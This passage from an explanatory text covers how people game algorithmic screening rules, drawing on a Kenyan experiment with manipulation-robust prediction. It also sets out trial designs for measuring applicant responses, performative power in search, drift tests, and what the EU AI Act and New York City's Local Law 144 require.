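*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment in Kenya in which disclosing a rule reversed a ranking in this way. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded habits such as how many calls and texts they made. Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people for resembling a certain type of person. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified the user as a high earner. Making more calls doesn't turn anyone into a high earner, so users who changed their habits for the money were gaming the rule.

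The researchers first measured how easily people change each habit by offering random payments for single behaviours. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent offered per text, but called only about 0.5 more people for each cent offered per person called during working hours.

They then built two rules for each target. The standard rule fits people's ordinary phone use as closely as possible, and the robust rule allows for the response. Take a habit with a natural level of x and a weight of β in the rule, and let a change of size s cost the person ½cs². That person does best by moving the habit to x + β/c. The robust rule therefore chooses α and β to minimise the average of

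(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where y is the payment that the researchers want the person to get. The standard rule minimises the same expression without the β/c. People differ in c, so a habit that some of them can change very cheaply becomes a poor guide, and the robust rule tends to give it less weight. In the rule for income, the standard version deducted 0.40 cents for every text sent and the robust version deducted 0.11.

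Finally, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the rules. Some saw the formula and a calculator, and others learned only what the app would try to predict. The table shows the typical error in the payments across all targets.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if people use their phones as usual | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual error, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
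| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

In the first row, which is equivalent to a backtest, the standard rule did better by 8 cents. Once people could see the formula, the robust rule did better by 51 cents. Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule did 9.3% worse than the secret standard rule, with a plausible range from about 1% to 18%.

People who knew only the target often guessed wrong about how to reach it. In that group, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who saw the formula.

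The researchers' model of gaming predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close to the actual $4.13. A firm that relied on the model without a trial would have chosen the right rule but greatly overestimated its advantage.

Nobody's job or visa was at stake in the experiment, and participants faced a new challenge each week, so people could respond much more strongly to a real gatekeeper. All of the participants had agreed to take part and were paid whatever their score, so the experiment can't show whether a disclosed rule deters people from applying. The method also treats every change in behavior as gaming. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight acknowledge that it doesn't cover a student who raises a test score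 by studying. An employer that used the method unchanged might give little weight to a skill that some people find easy to learn, even if learning it makes them better at the job.

### When a backtest is good enough

Measuring the response takes effort, and a firm can sometimes skip it. The best reason to do so is that the response is small, since the theory then limits the mistake. In the retraining theorem, if the new rule is a distance d from the one that past applicants responded to, the population moves by at most εd. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in a person's record, the new rule's average error in use differs from its error in the backtest by at most L × εd. A backtest is therefore fairly safe for a small adjustment to a long-standing rule and least safe for a new kind of assessment.

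The firm can compare this limit with the gap between two screeners. If one beats the other by 10 points in the backtest and no response could move either by more than 4, the ranking stands. The firm has to set the limit using knowledge from outside the backtest, either that the screener scores things people can't easily change, such as a nursing licence, or that few people have responded to similar rules. In the first years of the Texas top ten percent plan, for example, about 5% of the students with both a motive and an opportunity to choose a different high school did so, though the researchers treat that figure as a minimum. But a minority can matter a great deal when it is concentrated near the cutoff. In the gaming case, 150 people out of 1,000 changed anything, and precision fell by 12 points.

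Slow adaptation only sometimes justifies ignoring how applicants respond. If applicants need three years to adapt to a rule and the firm replaces it every year, each version will assess people who haven't adapted to it. But this holds only if the versions have little in common. Applicants can adapt to whatever stays the same, such as a preference for graduates or for fluent prose, and these adaptations accumulate. Rewording a CV is also much quicker than earning a degree, so a six-month evaluation will tend to detect gaming and miss improvement, which could lead a firm to hide criteria worth publishing.

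A small employer has a good reason not to measure whether precision has fallen, because it hires too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 60%, it would need to know the outcomes of about 225 people who passed before the change and 225 who passed after it. At 50 hires a year, that would take nine years. A large vendor or an immigration authority might have enough cases after one round.

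Surveys are a cheaper and rougher substitute for experiments. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) built robust rules from people's answers to hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. For the income rule, the survey gave about four fifths of the improvement predicted from experimentally measured costs. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the measured costs helped little and the survey didn't help at all. In the 2020 version of the paper, they asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. The forecasters overestimated how easy gaming was, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, so they had a good idea of which habits were easiest to change.

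### Why an ordinary A/B test fails

An employer could compare two screeners with an A/B test, which sends each application to one of them at random. Both screeners would then assess the same kind of applicant, which is normally the method's strength. But applicants prepare before they know which screener will assess them, so they respond to the possibility of either. The resulting pool is one that neither screener would produce if used alone.

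Suppose applications can go to either a keyword screener like the one in the four-case table or a work sample that nobody can prepare for, which passes 75% of qualified people and 25% of the rest. If the screener handles every application, 150 unqualified people learn to game it, as before. If it handles only half and the work sample handles the others, the expected benefit of gaming is halved, and only 75 learn to game it.

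| How the firm tests the screeners | Precision, keyword screener | Precision, work sample |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on people who haven't responded | 73% | 67% |
| A/B test, half the applications each | 66% | 67% |
| Each screener used for everyone | 60% | 67% |

The keyword screener does better than the work sample in the backtest, and the A/B test suggests that the two are about equal. In full use, the work sample is clearly more precise.

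The firm could tell each applicant in advance which screener to expect, so that the two halves prepare differently. That works only if applicants keep the information to themselves. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a rule disclosed to some people can leak to the whole market, and the firm can't then make it secret again. In their Kenya experiment, the researchers weren't worried about leaks afterward because nobody was going to use the rules again. During the experiment, they never gave anyone a secret version of a rule after that person had seen a disclosed one for the same target.

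A fixed number of places causes another problem. If people in one half of the test learn to score higher, they push out people in the other half, who then look worse than they would have without the test.

### Trials by region, job or period

A better trial randomises whole groups of people who all face the same rule. A retail chain could use a new screener in half of its regions, which works if most applicants look for jobs close to home. A large employer could instead randomise by type of job, since few people prepare for both accounting and driving jobs, but it would need many types of job to be sure that the rule caused the difference. An employer could also switch between two rules every few months. This works for quick responses that people can undo, such as CV wording, but not for skills, because someone who took a course under the spring rule still has the skill in the autumn.

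Group trials need more people because applicants from one region resemble each other, so each additional person adds less information. If 20 people pass in each region and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, the firm needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as in the earlier calculation, or about 440 for each rule, spread over 22 regions.

Leaks between regions make the response look smaller than it is. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants in the comparison regions learn to game the new rule and succeed, precision there falls to 68%, and the trial shows a loss of 8 points instead of 12. This can happen only if the comparison regions also use the new screener, without announcing it. Advice about the new rule may not help applicants who face a different screener.

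A trial is also smaller than the launch that follows it. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation company that tests a new routing model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. A few drivers who avoid a traffic jam hardly affect it, but if everyone takes the detour, the jam moves there. The researchers suggest using the share of trial users who change their route to estimate the share who will change it after the launch. For a hiring rule, this estimate may be too low because people are less likely to write coaching guides for a rule that applies in only one town.

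A gatekeeper that plans to publish its rule everywhere can publish it in different places on different, randomly chosen dates. Places still waiting serve as a comparison for places where the rule is already public. The gatekeeper can also track how the response grows in the early places, where CV wording might change in the first month and course enrolments in the second year. Because everyone eventually gets the information, this design is easier to defend than a permanent difference between regions.

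A national authority usually has to announce a new rule to everyone at once, but it can still learn something from the timing of the results. The first results, such as those from Canada's first draws after the 2026 change to job-offer points, come before applicants can respond in ways that take time. Later results also reflect these slower responses, along with everything else that has changed since, and only a comparison group could separate the two.

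### Trying a rule without announcing it

The most direct measurement compares a silent change with an announced one. A firm introduces the same screener in all its regions, tells applicants in half of them exactly what it looks for, and says nothing in the others. With the numbers from the four-case table, and gaming as the only response, precision is 73% in the silent regions and 60% in the announced ones, so the response lowers precision by about 12 points. If the backtest had shown 76%, the 3-point gap between it and the silent regions would have a different cause, such as a change in the labour market or a model that fitted the old data too closely.

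Precision alone can hide a large response. If 150 unqualified people game the screener after the announcement and another 150 become qualified, the screener passes 440 qualified and 180 unqualified people. That is 120 more qualified and 60 more unqualified people than it would pass without the announcement, yet its precision only falls from 73% to 71%.

Applicants can respond even to an unannounced rule, because they guess at its criteria. The participants who described themselves as more analytical for an AI had no information about its criteria. A trial of an unannounced rule therefore measures how the rule performs when applicants are guessing, and comparing it with a trial of the announced rule shows what the announcement adds.

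The ethical objection to a silent trial is that applicants don't know the criteria they are judged by. Some will fail who could have passed with a week's preparation, and others will prepare for the wrong thing. Many employers don't publish their criteria anyway, so a silent trial may leave their applicants no worse informed than usual. But a visa authority that has published a points table and let people plan years of study around it would break a promise by changing the table in secret.

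But a gatekeeper that refuses to run a trial imposes an untested rule on everyone. If the rule rejects many qualified people, it harms more of them than a trial would, and for longer. The disagreement is about how much a trial may disadvantage the people in it, and a firm can reduce that disadvantage in several ways. It can pass everyone who satisfies either the old screener or the new one, so the silent rule only adds people, provided places are not limited. It can also ask for consent, as the researchers in Kenya did, though people who agree may differ from those who don't.

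A firm can also run the new screener in the background while the old one makes every decision. No applicant loses anything, but the firm learns outcomes only for people the old screener accepted. To learn about the rest, it would have to accept some of them.

Secrecy also has legal limits. Björkegren and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. The law may rule out complete secrecy, but a firm could probably comply by describing its criteria in general terms without publishing every weight.

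### Measuring how far one system can move people

Before asking what kind of response a system causes, a regulator may want to know how much influence it has. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure for this. Let a₀ be the system's current rule and a an alternative that it could adopt. For each person, z(a₀) is what they do now and z(a) is what they would do under the alternative. Performative power is

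P = the largest value, over all the alternatives a, of the average of |z(a₀) − z(a)|.

Performative power counts each person's change, so opposite changes don't cancel. If a new rule led 100 out of 1,000 people to stop applying and 100 others to start, the number of applicants would stay the same, but performative power would be at least 0.2. An experiment that compares only the averages of two groups would show no effect, so experiments of this kind give a lower bound on performative power.

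Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a bound for online search. The European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service, and the case depended partly on how much a result's position affects clicks. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results each time a participant searched. Over five months they collected about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people.

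Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Adding advertisements or shopping boxes as well raised the loss to 66%, averaged over searches where such boxes naturally appear. The effect on Bing was larger, but less certain because participants rarely used it. For advertisements, *Performative Power* uses an earlier estimate that the first slot gets 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second, an increase of 21%.

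Randomising each search works here because a person's click on one search hardly affects the next, and nobody prepares for a search. The searcher is like a recruiter choosing from a ranked list, and the websites are like the applicants. Companies spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their pages to rank higher. The extension couldn't measure that response because it changed only what a few people saw. An employer could use the same method to measure how strongly a ranking tool steers its recruiters, but would need a group trial to find out how applicants adapt to the tool.

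Influence also depends on market share. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a search engine has great power over a business only if it strongly steers its own users and carries much of the business's traffic. A shop that is usually the top result on Google and gets half its visitors from there would lose about a third of all its visitors if it lost 66% of those clicks. If it got only a tenth of its visitors from Google, it would lose about 7%. A vendor that screens applicants for a tenth of the jobs in an occupation has similarly limited influence, however strongly people respond to it when they apply for those jobs.

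Performative power doesn't measure whether the influence is good. A rule that leads thousands of people to learn a useful language has a lot of performative power, and so does a rule that leads them to buy fake certificates.

### Tests for drift that the model causes

A firm without a comparison group may notice its applicants changing and wonder whether its own screener is the cause. Gower-Winter and colleagues developed their test for this situation. It replaces the model's decisions with an arbitrary pattern.

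In hiring, a firm might pass only applicants with under five years' experience in one period and only those with five or more in the next. Within each period, it compares the first hundred applicants with the last hundred to see whether the group being passed makes up a larger share by the end. A recession also changes the mix of applicants, but its effect wouldn't follow the firm's alternating pattern.

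In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected drift better with longer periods, because the feedback had more time to build up. With short periods, it often missed weak effects. It also missed drift more often when the pattern decided only some of the cases and the normal model decided the rest, which is the setup a firm would want so that it could keep hiring sensibly. In some settings, false alarms were far more common than the 1% that the statistical threshold implies.

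Few employers have 100,000 applicants who respond within weeks. Someone who needs two years to earn a degree won't react to a pattern that flips every month, so the test can find only fast responses. It also can't distinguish gaming from improvement. It can detect people staying away only if one group does so at a higher rate than the other, because otherwise the mix of applicants stays the same.

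### What to report after each round

Without running any trial, a gatekeeper can publish a few figures after each round of applications that make a response visible.

- **Qualified people selected.** This should be a number, because a share can stay the same while the number falls.
- **People who stopped applying.** A hospital could compare its applicants with the number of newly licensed nurses in the region, and also count people who start an application and abandon it.
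- **The link between score and outcome in each cohort.** The firm asks whether people with a score of 70 do as well this year as last year. If it has retrained its model, it needs to keep the old version and score the new applicants with that too, since a 70 may now mean something different.
- **Applicants' costs.** If 1,000 people each spend 40 minutes on an interview, they spend 667 hours between them, and most of them get nothing for it.
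- **All of these by group.** Small groups need several years of data. If 40 people from a group are hired and 73% turn out to be qualified, the margin of error is about 14 points.

Together, these figures show which response has probably taken place. The table includes the four cases from the start and the case in which 100 qualified and 150 unqualified people do not apply.

| | No response | Gaming | Improvement | Qualified people stay away | Both kinds stay away |
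|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 750 |
| Share who pass | 44% | 53% | 53% | 40% | 44% |
| Precision | 73% | 60% | 83% | 67% | 73% |
| Qualified people selected | 320 | 320 | 440 | 240 | 240 |

Precision falls both when people game the screener and when qualified people stay away, but the share who pass rises in the first case and falls in the second. In the last column, precision and the share who pass are the same as with no response, and only the numbers of people show the loss. In practice, different responses happen together, and a recession can bring in enough new applicants to hide the people who left, so the outside count matters even when the total hasn't fallen.

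Most of the methods in this section can miss changes in who applies, and a backtest always does. An A/B test across applicants has one shared pool, so it can't show which screener drove people away. The Kenyan design started from people who had already signed up, so it misses anyone who was put off before then. A group trial can detect the change, but only if the firm compares the number of applicants in each region with the number of people there who could have applied. A survey of people who considered applying and didn't would help explain the change.

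### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act classes many systems for recruitment, university admission and migration as high-risk. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs (feedback loops). This rule covers a screener that updates itself on the people it accepted, but it doesn't clearly cover a fixed screener whose applicants adapt to it. Developers must also examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, which could include a model that a vendor retrains every year.

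The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and organisations that use one must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. These duties could cover nearly everything in the table above, but the Act doesn't explicitly require providers to count the people who stopped applying. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as recruitment until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date now applies to their system.

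New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. These employers couldn't hide the tool's use from candidates in a silent trial, though they might still withhold the details of how it scores people.

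The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the tool passes 100 of each, the ratio for women is 1. If half the women stop applying the next year and the tool passes 50 of the remaining 100, the ratio is still 1, although the employer has lost half of the women it would have selected. The ratio can even improve when people give up. If the tool passes 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, the ratio for women is 0.6. If 80 of the women it would have rejected then stop applying, the ratio rises to 1.

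The published summary also has to state how many people applied from each group, so someone who compared two years of audits could notice that fewer women had applied. The law doesn't require that comparison, or any check of whether the people the tool selected turned out to be qualified.
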